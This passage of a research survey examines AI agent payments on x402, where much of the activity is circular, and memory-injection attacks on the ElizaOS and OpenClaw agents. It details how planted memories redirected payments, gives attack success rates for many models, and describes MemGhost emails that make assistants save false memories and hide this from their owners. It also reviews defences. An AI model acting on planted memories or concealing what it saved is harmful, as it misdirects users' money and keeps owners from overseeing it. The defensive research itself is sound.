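| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | x402 on Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given | Not given |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
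| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | 18 cents |
| TRM Labs, in Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, published in September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Keyrock, in OpenZeppelin | Payments by AI agents, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | Over $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, after adjustments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

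The counts by Ling and colleagues and by TRM Labs agree fairly well, given that the first ends in June and the second runs through the summer. The Chainalysis figure is harder to reconcile with them. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base up to 23 June, so either payments almost stopped over the summer or Chainalysis applies a narrower rule. A narrower rule seems more likely, since an earlier Chainalysis study, also from June, reportedly put the total at just over 100 million.

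Analysts need a rule for identifying x402 payments because the blockchain doesn't label them. Ling and colleagues counted a USDC transfer on Base if it used a signed authorisation and came from one of 30 known facilitators. Without the list of facilitators, the number of payments would have been only slightly higher (140.3 million), but their value would have risen from $44 million to $772 million. If they had counted every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed such an authorisation, the value would have been $42 billion. The estimated value therefore depends almost entirely on which transfers the analyst excludes, though the number of payments is fairly stable.

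Bitquery, a blockchain data company, applied a broader rule across several networks and found that Arbitrum had under 2% of the payments but 90% of the dollars. Almost all of that money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains, with a median payment of $749. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) used a much narrower rule, counting only payments that passed through a particular settlement contract on Base. It found 432,913 payments worth $130,171 in total, and most of that money moved in circular transfers on a single day.

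### Payments that go in circles

Ling and colleagues tried to determine how many of the 136.7 million payments on Base were between independent buyers and sellers. Investigators normally detect fake trading by looking for automated, regular payments of identical amounts, but an agent making genuine purchases at a tenth of a cent per request produces the same pattern. Ling and colleagues therefore traced the money to see whether it ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that had sent it.

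They grouped wallets that had received their first money from the same unusual source, or whose addresses shared an improbable pattern, and sorted the payments into three classes:

- **Fictitious** payments went from a wallet to itself or stayed in a group that no money ever left. They made up 21% of the payments and 54% of the value.
- **Internal** payments stayed within a group from which at least some money did leave. They made up 64% of the payments and 17% of the value.
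- **Unattributed** payments reached someone outside any group that the researchers could identify. They made up 15% of the payments and 29% of the value.

Three wallets made 27.1 million of the fictitious payments by paying themselves. All three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025. The largest internal group centred on a service called lnpay. One wallet put in $10,000 and distributed it among 337 others in amounts of $40 or $50. Those 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address, which returned 98% of the $415,765 it received to the wallet that had supplied the money.

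The internal payments may be genuine. A company that runs wallets for many customers' agents might fund them all from one account and record real purchases as transfers among its own addresses. Ling and colleagues therefore do not call this class of payments manufactured. They argue only that such transfers cannot count as independent adoption, just as entries in a payment company's own books are not sales. However, the protocol does not require sending the money back to the original funder, and it is hard to see what honest purpose that would serve.

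Inflating the count is also cheap. Gas for all 136.7 million payments cost about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid it. Ling and colleagues conclude that the number of settlements reflects how easily someone can manufacture activity, not how many people have adopted the protocol.

Chainalysis has other evidence that the activity is real. Grigera Naón reports that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and that about 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. This could mean that developers now give their agents regular budgets, but a script that fills hundreds of wallets and has them pay immediately would produce the same numbers. In one group that Ling and colleagues traced, the money came back 16 seconds after a payer received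 it.

The earlier Chainalysis study allowed for some of this. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, it attributed much of the first surge to PING, a memecoin that people could create by making small x402 payments. It also separated "testers", whose wallets begin by paying themselves, from wallets that pay others, and found that testers had become four times as likely to go on to pay another wallet. This rate is more informative than the raw total, though the other wallet may have the same owner.

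### How TRM Labs looked for agents

In an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge examined whether the payers were agents, which the other counts leave out. Hodge started with the full $52.7 million and removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million that might be real commerce.

Hodge then applied two tests to identify payers that might be agents. A payer passed the permissive test if a facilitator had submitted its payments, the payments averaged under a dollar, and the amounts varied. To pass the strict test, a payer also had to sustain this pattern for months and either appear in a public registry of agents under ERC-8004 or have paid more than one seller. Over more than a year, payers that passed the permissive test accounted for about $1.9 million, or 7.5% of the $25.62 million, and those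 that passed the strict test accounted for about $150,000, or 0.6%.

The tests are based on the idea that an agent explores different services, while a script pays the same price repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that they may undercount agents, because many current agents have a single job and would look like scripts. The registry is also a weak indicator, because registration is voluntary and most participants don't register.

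The requirement that payments average less than a dollar may matter even more. The June study by Chainalysis found that payments of a dollar or more made up 95% of the value on Base. A test that excludes payers with a higher average will, almost by definition, exclude most of the money, along with any agent that books flights. Hodge could still be right, since much of that money clearly does not come from agents buying things, but the upper figure of 7.5% is not a true maximum. That figure is also a share of dollars, and agents that make tiny payments could account for a larger share of the 198.9 million transactions.

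Even so, the two critical studies support each other. Of the money that Ling and colleagues could not attribute to a group, only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue. They treat this as the least that independent buyers spent, and $20.3 million as the most. Their lower figure is close to Hodge's, although theirs covers payments to sellers that outsiders can name, while Hodge's covers payments from buyers that behave like agents. The records appear to show a working payment system and some real purchases by software, but not 138 million purchases by AI agents. The amount agents spend is still uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

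These figures are discouraging for agents that are supposed to cover their running costs from their earnings, such as Conway Research's automatons. Hodge estimates that all the agents on x402 together spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base in June 2026, but they used only 811 payment addresses, 187 of which had never received a payment. The median lifetime earnings of the remaining addresses were $3.96, which would pay for less than 21 hours on a server with an enclave at the price Jin and colleagues paid.

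## ElizaOS: false memories that redirect payments

A wallet with a strict daily limit will still pay the wrong person if the agent gives it the wrong address. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), first posted in March 2025, showed how a stranger could supply that address through the agent's memory. The researchers, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, planted a false entry on one chat service, and it misdirected another user's payment on a different one. They also measured how often four language models would act on such entries. The 2026 version of the paper, for the Financial Cryptography conference, gives the detailed results.

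### One memory for every user

ElizaOS is the open-source software that ran Spore.fun's agents. A developer writes a character file that sets the agent's personality and language model, and adds plugins for tasks such as posting on X, chatting on Discord or sending cryptocurrency. Bots built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in early 2025.

The plugins hold the private keys and passwords, which the model never sees. The model only decides when a plugin should act and fills in details such as the amount and the recipient. This makes it hard to trick the model into revealing a key, but an attacker who can change the recipient can steal funds without one.

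ElizaOS saves its entire conversation history, from all users and platforms, in a database that survives restarts, and every plugin uses this shared history. The sharing is deliberate, because many of these agents serve online groups that vote on how to spend common funds, and members want the agent to remember the group's decisions. But neither ElizaOS nor the model checks who wrote an entry. The trolls exploited a very similar design when they taught a Spore.fun agent their insults by repeating them.

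### From a false entry to a wrong payment

Patlan and colleagues write everything the model has in front of it at step *t* as a context with four parts:

$$c_t = (p_t,\ d_t,\ k,\ h_t)$$

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is outside data such as web pages, *k* is fixed knowledge from the developer, and *h* is the stored history. An ordinary prompt injection changes *p* or *d*, and it usually has to work before the session ends because the text is then gone. Memory injection changes *h*, which the software loads again in later sessions.

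An attacker with access to the database can edit *h* directly. Other attackers have to send text through an ordinary channel and rely on the agent to save it. This indirect memory injection begins as a prompt injection, but the attacker wants the agent to remember the text rather than act on it immediately.

The main demonstration used the indirect route:

1. On Discord, one user sent the agent a message containing false instructions about where payments should go. The agent's reply dealt only with a harmless question in the same message.
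2. ElizaOS saved the whole message in the shared history.
3. On X, another user asked the agent to send a small sum to a particular address.
4. ElizaOS loaded the history, and the model treated the false instructions as an established rule.
5. The plugin sent the money to the attacker's address.

The agent's reply on X showed the wrong address, but nobody had to approve the transfer before the money moved. The researchers used Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum, so no real money was lost. They also redirected a transfer on a test network for Cosmos, another blockchain, by editing the database of a Cosmos agent. The one demonstration with real money was an ordinary prompt injection, in which a stranger replied on X asking for 0.001 ether, worth about two dollars, and the agent paid.

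The researchers could stop that simple request by tagging text from X and telling the model to treat it as data. But no defence of this kind blocked a stranger's request if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The genuine transfer was in the shared history, and the new request resembled it. A true memory can therefore help an attacker if the agent takes it as a sign that payments are normal.

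### 685 attacks on four models

The live demonstrations prove that the attack was possible in real software, but they are too few to show how often it would succeed. To measure this, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of 166 simulated tasks and 685 attack cases. Of the tasks, 32 cover basic operations such as transfers, 94 cover trading, and 40 cover group votes and digital collectibles. The attacker might want the agent to change a recipient, buy a different token or switch a vote. Software checks the resulting accounts and records, so the scores do not depend on another model's judgement.

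The main comparison used the 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. It covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025. Both kinds of attack used the same core text. For prompt attacks, the researchers put it in the agent's tool results, with the most persuasive framing known from earlier work. For memory attacks, they presented it neutrally, as a summary of past actions.

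They also tried three system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The default had no special warnings. The "secure" prompt warned against risky instructions, including any in memory, and the "confirmation" prompt required the user's approval before every transaction. All three came with a marker labelling retrieved text as data. The table pools the published results across the three kinds of task.

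| System prompt | Prompt attacks that succeeded | Memory attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, all four models | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Secure, all four models | 25% | 71% | 87% |
| Confirmation, all four models | 9% | 49% | 35% |
| Default, Sonnet 3.7 only | 2% | 75% | 93% |
| Secure, Sonnet 3.7 only | 1% | 51% | 93% |
| Confirmation, Sonnet 3.7 only | 1% | 40% | 75% |

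The secure prompt halved the success rate of prompt attacks with almost no downside, but it reduced the success rate of memory attacks by only about a sixth. Nearly all prompt attacks on Sonnet 3.7 failed even without a warning, but memory attacks on it succeeded 55% of the time on average across the three prompts.

Requiring confirmation made the agent safer but much less useful. GPT-4o completed 90% of ordinary tasks with the default prompt and 19% with the confirmation prompt, probably because the simulation had no user to answer when the agent asked for approval. If so, the confirmation prompt would interrupt real users rather than make tasks fail. More worryingly, about half of the memory attacks still succeeded. Some of the false entries stated that the user had already approved the action. A real user might not catch the error either. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d’Oleire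 Uquillas writes that the agent would ask for permission but still propose the attacker's address.

These percentages are not the chance that an attack on a real agent would succeed. That requires three things to happen:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

CrAIBench measures only the last factor, because the researchers put the false entry straight into the model's context. In the version of ElizaOS they examined, the other two factors were probably close to 1 for a recent message, since the software saved everything and always reloaded recent history. An agent that saves more selectively would be less vulnerable.

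The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between memory and prompt attacks. In a sample run from Patlan and colleagues, the false memory is in a message labelled as the user's, whereas the prompt attacks were in tool results. Developers generally train models to trust users more than tools, so part of the difference may come from where the text was placed. But any agent that puts its memories in an equally trusted position has the same weakness.

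### Why warnings did less for stored text

A typical warning tells the model to ignore instructions unrelated to the user's task when they appear in outside data. A false memory, however, appears to be part of the agent's own past and can concern the task the user requested. The secure prompt told the model to disregard memories unrelated to the current task, but a note about where to send payments is relevant when the task is a payment.

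Programs that screen for prompt injection did little better. Of the three that the researchers tried with GPT-4o, Meta's PromptGuard 2 did best, but it still missed around half of the false memories. DataSentinel hardly helped, and it raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary tasks. Patlan and colleagues suspect that these programs look for text that gives the model an order, whereas a false memory looks like an order the agent accepted long ago.

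Extra training worked far better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories attached and 3,000 ordinary requests. They then tested it on CrAIBench's 31 single-step tasks, with 121 attacks:

| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | Memory attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
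| No added defence | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| Defensive prompt | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

The training examples included short explanations of why the right action was right. Without them, the attack rate was 8.3%. Fine-tuning looks promising, but only for simple tasks and attacks much like those in the training data. The study did not test attacks rewritten to get past the fine-tuned model.

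A wallet's list of approved recipients would have stopped the redirected transfer. Patlan and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such lists impractical for people who often pay new addresses. They regard manual confirmation as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation, and they would rather train models to handle money as carefully as an auditor would. They may be right about a trading agent that deals with new contracts every day. But an agent that pays the same ten suppliers each month needs only a short list, so there is little reason to rely on the model's judgement instead.

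Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, took a similar view in a reply to Ars Technica in May 2025. He compared an agent's actions to buttons on a web page and said that operators should restrict which actions an agent can take. In his view, access controls, demonstrated in a newer version of ElizaOS, largely solve the problem the paper describes, though it will become harder to solve once agents control whole computers.

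Access controls would stop a stranger on X from getting money by asking for it. They might not have stopped the Discord attack, because the user who requested the payment could have been authorized to make it. To prevent that attack, the operator would have to restrict who can receive payments or keep one user's messages out of another user's history.

### Results on newer models

The models tested in CrAIBench are now old, and newer ones are better at resisting ordinary prompt injection. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) ran wallet agents on Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model in 20 short episodes. Both models ignored a fake invoice with a thief's address, but both proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service they had found in planted documentation. Checks outside the model blocked the deposit. None of these attacks went through the agents' memory.

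Memory attacks have remained effective on many newer models, although the models vary widely. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested each stage separately on six models. They hid text in documents to make an assistant save a false fact about its user, then checked whether the fact affected its work in a later session. They compared a simple attack with one that another language model had refined through trial and error. These are the results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions:

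| Model | Saved, simple attack | Saved, refined attack | Acted on, if retrieved for a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 67% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.5% | 81% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 59.5% | 88.5% | 80% |

The two GPT models looked nearly immune until the attacker put in more effort, so a low score against a simple attack is weak evidence of safety. Sonnet 4.6 was protected mainly because it rarely saved the false memories, but it acted on most of those it was given. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that the software retrieved a false memory at least 94% of the time when the later task was related to it, and at most 18% when it was not. When a separate program managed the memory and the later task was related, 3% to 66% of the attacks on agents' actions succeeded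 from start to finish, depending on the model.

Better instructions helped more than they had in the Princeton study, perhaps because they targeted the moment of saving. With automatically optimised warnings, no model saved more than 2.5% of this group of false memories. When the attackers adapted to the warnings, the rate rose to 37.5% on Kimi K2.6 and 7% on GPT-5.5, but stayed at zero on Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

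Two studies from November 2026 followed false memories for longer. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in plain files. Both agents were run on the 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, an imported note changed the payee named in later expense summaries. When an agent had saved a false rule from outside content, the rule changed its later decision in 59% to 76% of cases. In over half of the cases, the agent followed the rule and also completed the user's task with no sign of trouble, so someone checking only whether the task was done would miss the problem.

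Their design made saving likely because the first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 5.5, text on a seller's web page asked the agent to favour a poor product from then on. Haiku saved the rule in 60% of runs and followed it in 42.5%. In Motwani's simulated back office, the same model saved only 6% of the planted items, possibly because a new payout account looks more suspicious than a preference among products. Motwani's test is the closest of these to the ElizaOS case, and it suggests that some current models handle false payment details well while others still fail badly.

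In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6-Luna, over sequences of up to 60 tasks. All five were vulnerable, but to very different degrees, so an operator's choice of memory software matters as well as the choice of model. They also tracked how false memories spread. When an agent acts on a false entry, the software may save a record of the action, which can mislead the agent again even if the original entry is deleted.

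A defence can also block a stored instruction at the point of use. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested six defences in a simulated email system, and only removing the agent's tool for recalling memories consistently disrupted the attack. Even then, models found the instruction if they could search the original documents again. An agent without recall is safer but loses most of the benefit of having a memory.

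### The 55 ether that ElizaOS did not lose

*ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH*, an incident report by the security company PointGuard AI, gets both the agent and the method wrong in its account of a 55.5 ether loss. It says that attackers planted false memories in an ElizaOS agent, which then sent them the ether, and that they needed no stolen credentials or server access. The report appears to combine the Princeton study, in which the real payment was 0.001 ether, with an unrelated theft.

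AIXBT, the agent that lost the money, posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), it was built on Virtuals Protocol, not ElizaOS. On 18 March 2025, someone gained access to the dashboard AIXBT's team used to control the agent and queued two malicious replies. The agent then sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, from a wallet it used for model portfolios. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* also identifies the dashboard as the point of entry.

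Some of the confusion came from AIXBT itself, which posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* points out that the bot also gave the wrong amount, 30 ether. The bot's maintainer, 0rxbt, denied that anyone had manipulated the agent and blamed the break-in. 0rxbt is more credible than the bot, because a language model cannot tell from a message whether an intruder queued it. But 0rxbt had a reason to defend the agent, whose token fell by more than 21% that day, and The Block noted that no detailed technical account was available.

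The agent did act on malicious text, so "prompt injection" may be a fair description of the last step. None of these accounts of the theft mentions false memories, though, and better checks on memory would probably not have prevented it. AIXBT needed a more secure dashboard and a payment limit that someone who broke into the dashboard could not change.

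## OpenClaw: an assistant that keeps its memory in files

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that usually works for one person, whereas ElizaOS put many people's messages into one shared database. OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in text files that its owner can open and edit. It can use the owner's email, calendar and documents. The owner talks to it in a chat, and a scheduler starts it at set times for standing jobs such as checking the inbox. Remembering what it has learned makes the assistant much more useful, but some of what it learns comes from emails that anyone can send.

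### What the files contain

According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software has saved to files on disk. The files are in Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and lists.

| File | What it contains | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, written as instructions | At the start of each session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | At the start of each session |
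| Daily notes, one or more files per date | Observations and work in progress | When the agent searches for them; the last two days' notes also load after a reset |
| DREAMS.md | Summaries of changes to long-term memory | Not automatically; it is for the owner to read |

Suppose the owner mentions on Tuesday that she has moved her company's website to a new server. The agent writes this in Tuesday's note. If the conversation grows too long, the software summarises it, but first runs a hidden turn that prompts the model to save anything important. A scheduled process called dreaming later scores the notes, partly by how often the agent has retrieved them. A model merges the highest-scoring notes into MEMORY.md and removes facts that they replace, such as the old server's name. In later sessions, the software pastes MEMORY.md into the context window before the owner types anything.

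An earlier version of OpenClaw kept preferences in MEMORY.md too. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* explains the separate file, USER.md, by citing research in which models stopped following a stated preference after a few turns. The models followed it better when the software repeated it as an instruction close to the request. Entries in USER.md therefore begin with words like "Always" or "Never". When a preference changes, the new instruction replaces the old one, because a model given both often follows the old one.

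For unfinished work, a note can record what remains to be done, who has to approve it and when the note stops applying. The note doesn't enforce the approval, so OpenClaw advises owners to use its permission settings for that. OpenClaw handles reminders separately so that they don't depend on the model remembering them. A request to do something on Friday becomes a scheduled task. A request to mention the changelog when the next release comes up becomes a "standing intent", a database entry with keywords that ordinary code compares with each incoming message.

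Because the memory is ordinary text, the owner can replace the model and keep the files, though a new model may interpret the same notes differently. OpenClaw can also import memory files from other agents: Codex, Claude Code and Hermes. It puts them in a separate folder, where the agent can search them, and doesn't add them to MEMORY.md.

### How much memory helps

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from tests of agents on simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. The tasks came in series of five sessions. For example, a customer might agree on a refund with the agent in one session but ask it not to pay yet, then ask for the refund in a later session without repeating the amount. Software checked in advance that nothing in the later session revealed the amount, and checked afterwards that the agent had made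 the right change. The main study covered 23,440 sessions and cost $42.57.

Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact, although it completed 83% to 100% of the others. With memory, it completed 55% to 100% of the simplest dependent tasks, depending on the field and the type of memory. The score of zero without memory is a result of the experiment's design, since no model can work out a refund that it has no record of. The experiment therefore measures how well memory works when a task requires it, but not how often real tasks require it.

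The type of memory mattered most when a fact had changed between sessions. Agents that searched old sessions for similar text often found the old and new values together, and completed 30% to 95% of these tasks, depending on the model and field. Agents whose memory was a summary, rewritten after every session, completed 80% to 100%. In the pilot, combining search with a regularly updated list of facts did worse on changed facts than the list alone, because the search brought back outdated values. OpenClaw combines searchable notes with a rewritten MEMORY.md, so it could have the same weakness, although Mishra and Mishra tested their own versions of these designs and no commercial or open-source products.

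The agent also did not always use the right fact when search found it. Search returned the correct, latest value in 55 of the pilot's sessions involving changed facts, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

Memory was cheap in these tests. On simple customer support tasks, a session cost about $0.0005 without memory, $0.0007 with the list of facts, and $0.0013 when the agent reread every earlier conversation in full.

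The study also offers some indirect evidence that memory can survive a change of model. In the larger part of the study, GPT-4.1 mini maintained the memories while three different models acted on them, and all three did well with the rewritten summaries. However, no agent changed models partway through a series.

Other results are more mixed. *RPMem* (2026) tested whether assistants could follow a user's preferences across sessions, using five language models. Accuracy rose by 6 to 20 percentage points over the better of two alternatives, giving the model either no history or all of it. But RPMem stores its memory as learned numbers, which an owner cannot read or correct in a text editor. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) had a model answer the same questions with and without a particular memory. The memory helped more when it contained the answer, but ordinary search missed most of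 the memories that did.

Du argues that giving an agent memory often makes more difference than switching models. *Continual-ARC* (2026) found a counterexample in OpenClaw, which it tested on a long series of tasks, some of them repeated. Dreaming ran every hour but moved no notes into MEMORY.md. To keep out junk, the rules required a note to have three recall signals and three different searches by the agent, and no note had more than two signals. Across 333 repeats of tasks the agent had solved before, its memory never retrieved the earlier correct answer. This was partly because the researchers had left memory search unconfigured, and most searches at the lowest effort setting failed. But in a shorter run with search configured, dreaming still promoted nothing and the results didn't measurably improve.

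Mishra and Mishra also ran a small test on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It scored only 75% on changed refunds even when given every earlier conversation, while the other models scored 100%. Opus quoted the right amount but sometimes refused to pay, objecting that the record "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", and asked for a supervisor's approval. The test counted this as a failure, but it is a sensible reaction to an unverified stored claim about money.

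### MemGhost: a false memory from one email

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a stranger could give a personal assistant a false memory by sending its owner a single email. Their system, MemGhost, is a small language model that they trained to write such emails by practising on a simulated assistant. It got no feedback from the real assistant and had only one attempt per case. An attack succeeded only if all three of these things happened:

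1. The assistant saved the false information to its memory.
2. Its visible reply to the owner didn't reveal the false information or mention that it had saved anything.
3. The false information affected its answer to a related request in a later session, when the email was no longer in the context window.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 cases of false facts or preferences that could harm someone's health, finances, security or work. They put each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour, using 52 for training and 56 for testing. In each test, the assistant read a real mailbox with the malicious email among harmless ones. The two Claude models ran in an agent built on the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers, and the other models ran in OpenClaw.

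| Model | Scheduled inbox check | Owner asks for a summary | Owner also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% | Not reported |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% | Not reported |

The widely quoted figures of 87.5% and 71.4% thus come from scheduled checks, when the owner isn't watching. They correspond to 49 and 40 of the 56 test cases, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Zhang and colleagues had already discarded the false memories that wouldn't have affected GPT-5.4, which favours the attack, especially on that model, though a real attacker could do the same. The researchers also assumed that the email had got past any spam filter.

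Five simpler attacks, such as an email that just asked the assistant to quietly save something, never got GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 to save the false information. Sonnet 4.6 also rarely saved false memories in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, which used different agent software. But during scheduled checks, MemGhost got Sonnet 4.6 to save 73% of the false memories it tried to plant.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's plain text files with Mem0, a separate memory system that uses a vector index, 85.7% of the attacks during scheduled checks still succeeded, so the text files were not the cause.

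### What the owner could see

The owner in these tests sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls, and doesn't routinely open the memory files. Both assumptions are realistic. OpenClaw hides tool calls to keep the chat readable, and a scheduled check that finds nothing urgent normally sends no message. OpenClaw keeps its promise of no hidden state in the sense that the owner can read the assistant's memory in files on disk, but few owners will read MEMORY.md after every email.

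When the owner asked for a summary, MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false information in 98% of cases. It still did comparatively well because it tended to write out its reasoning in the chat, where the owner could see what had happened. This habit is otherwise a flaw, because models that give short, tidy replies are more pleasant to use. But short replies also make an attack harder to notice.

The last column of the table shows what happens when the owner, as a simple precaution, asks the assistant to list what it checked and what it did. On GPT-5.4, the rate of complete attack success fell from 75% to 1.8%, but the assistant still saved the false information in 68% of cases. Asking exposed most of the attacks but did not prevent them, so the owner would still have to read the reply, recognise the problem and delete the entry. The precaution also doesn't help with scheduled checks that produce no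 message.

Three existing defences did worse. DataSentinel, which had hardly helped in the ElizaOS study either, missed 92% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false information 49% of the time. AgentDoG, which examines everything the agent did, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the agent built with the Claude Code SDK. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where memories come from, asking the owner before saving sensitive ones, and keeping audit logs, but they tested none of these.

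### Recording where a note came from

In August 2026, about a month after the MemGhost paper, OpenClaw released a system for tracking where memories come from (*v2026.8.1*). Each entry in the memory index now has a label showing whether it came from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. Ordinary code assigns the labels and stores them apart from the text, so text in a planted note saying it came from the owner does not make the note trusted. After the agent reads a web page, the software treats everything the model writes as untrusted until the owner's next message. Dreaming never promotes untrusted notes to MEMORY.md, however often the agent retrieves them, and it excludes anything from scheduled checks, where MemGhost was most effective.

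OpenClaw acknowledges that the system tracks outside content only from tools that declare it, and that a tool with the necessary access can still write to the files directly. The two main documentation pages also conflict on how the daily notes, where untrusted text goes, reach the model. According to one, recent notes load automatically after a reset, while according to the other, daily notes reach the model only when the agent looks for them.

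The trust records can also cause problems for the owner. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains that each of the two main files has a single record. If the owner edits MEMORY.md in a text editor and the agent later adds a line, the software detects the unexpected change, marks the whole file as untrusted and no longer loads it automatically. A diagnostic command reports the problem, but an owner who doesn't run it may only notice that the assistant has become forgetful.

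OpenClaw describes the research behind its design as context, not as validation. The best support for the principle comes from other systems, including Motwani's simulated back office, where labels worked much better when software enforced them.

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a more thorough version of the idea on OpenClaw. It divided OpenClaw's memory into fixed rules, trusted notes and untrusted notes, and the agent into four processes. The process that reads outside content can write only untrusted notes and cannot act on the outside world. The planning and acting processes never see those notes. A fourth process can move a note into trusted memory only if the note agrees with the rules or with notes already there.

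Ma and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on four models. Some made the agent send copies of messages to a stranger, and others made it consult a false source of information. Without a defence, 372 of 480 attacks succeeded. With ZoneClaw, 6 did, and the agent still completed its task correctly in 458 of 480 trials. On Sonnet 4.6, the best of four rival defences let half of the attacks through, while ZoneClaw stopped all 120. The untrusted notes nearly always remained in storage, so the agent could learn from outside content without following instructions in it.

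These results are excellent, but they come from the system's own designers. Attackers who knew the design also failed in 30 trials of two strategies. ZoneClaw used fewer tokens than the other defences, but it was slow because its processes take turns. It is also so strict that it may never promote a true fact from outside if nothing in trusted memory supports it. In a separate test, though, the gatekeeping process accepted three harmless facts in all 30 trials.

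### Asking, reviewing, undoing and expiring

Asking the owner before every save would have exposed MemGhost's false memories, if the request came from software and not from the model. But the owner isn't there during a scheduled check, so the assistant would have to hold its notes until later. People who receive many such requests also tend to approve them without reading them. In Motwani's test, a simulated user who had to confirm payments, not saved notes, approved some bad requests.

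Reviewing changes afterwards is less intrusive. OpenClaw summarises each rewrite of MEMORY.md in DREAMS.md and has a settings page for browsing memories. None of these studies measured whether owners use such tools or notice a false entry among true ones. A well-made false memory looks like an ordinary preference or fact, so the record of where it came from may be the owner's only sign that it is false.

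To undo a bad change, the owner needs an earlier version. OpenClaw saves a copy of MEMORY.md each time before dreaming rewrites it. Memoir, an add-on for OpenClaw, saves every write as a separate version that the owner can inspect, trace to its origin and reverse. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) also proposes rollback points, along with checks on new entries and a quarantine for suspicious ones. Restoring a version is technically simple, but if someone discovers in July that a note from early June is false, going back to May also erases a month of true notes. Restoring a version also cannot recover a payment the agent has made in the meantime.

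Deleting by source is more precise. OpenClaw's "memory forget" command removes the entries it can trace to a chosen session and stops the software from learning them again. If an entry combines facts from several sessions, the command deletes the whole entry. It may miss paraphrases and changes that the agent made to the files directly, and MemGhost worked by getting agents to change their stored files. OpenClaw lists such changes for the owner to check by hand. The command and version histories are both sensible features, but these sources report no test of either against a real attack.

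Expiry dates limit the damage from entries that nobody reviews. OpenClaw's standing intents expire after 90 days by default. Ordinary notes don't expire, but they become harder to find. If a note is *t* days old, the search multiplies its relevance *r* and its importance *w* by a factor that halves every 30 days:

$$\text{score} = r \times w \times 2^{-t/30}$$

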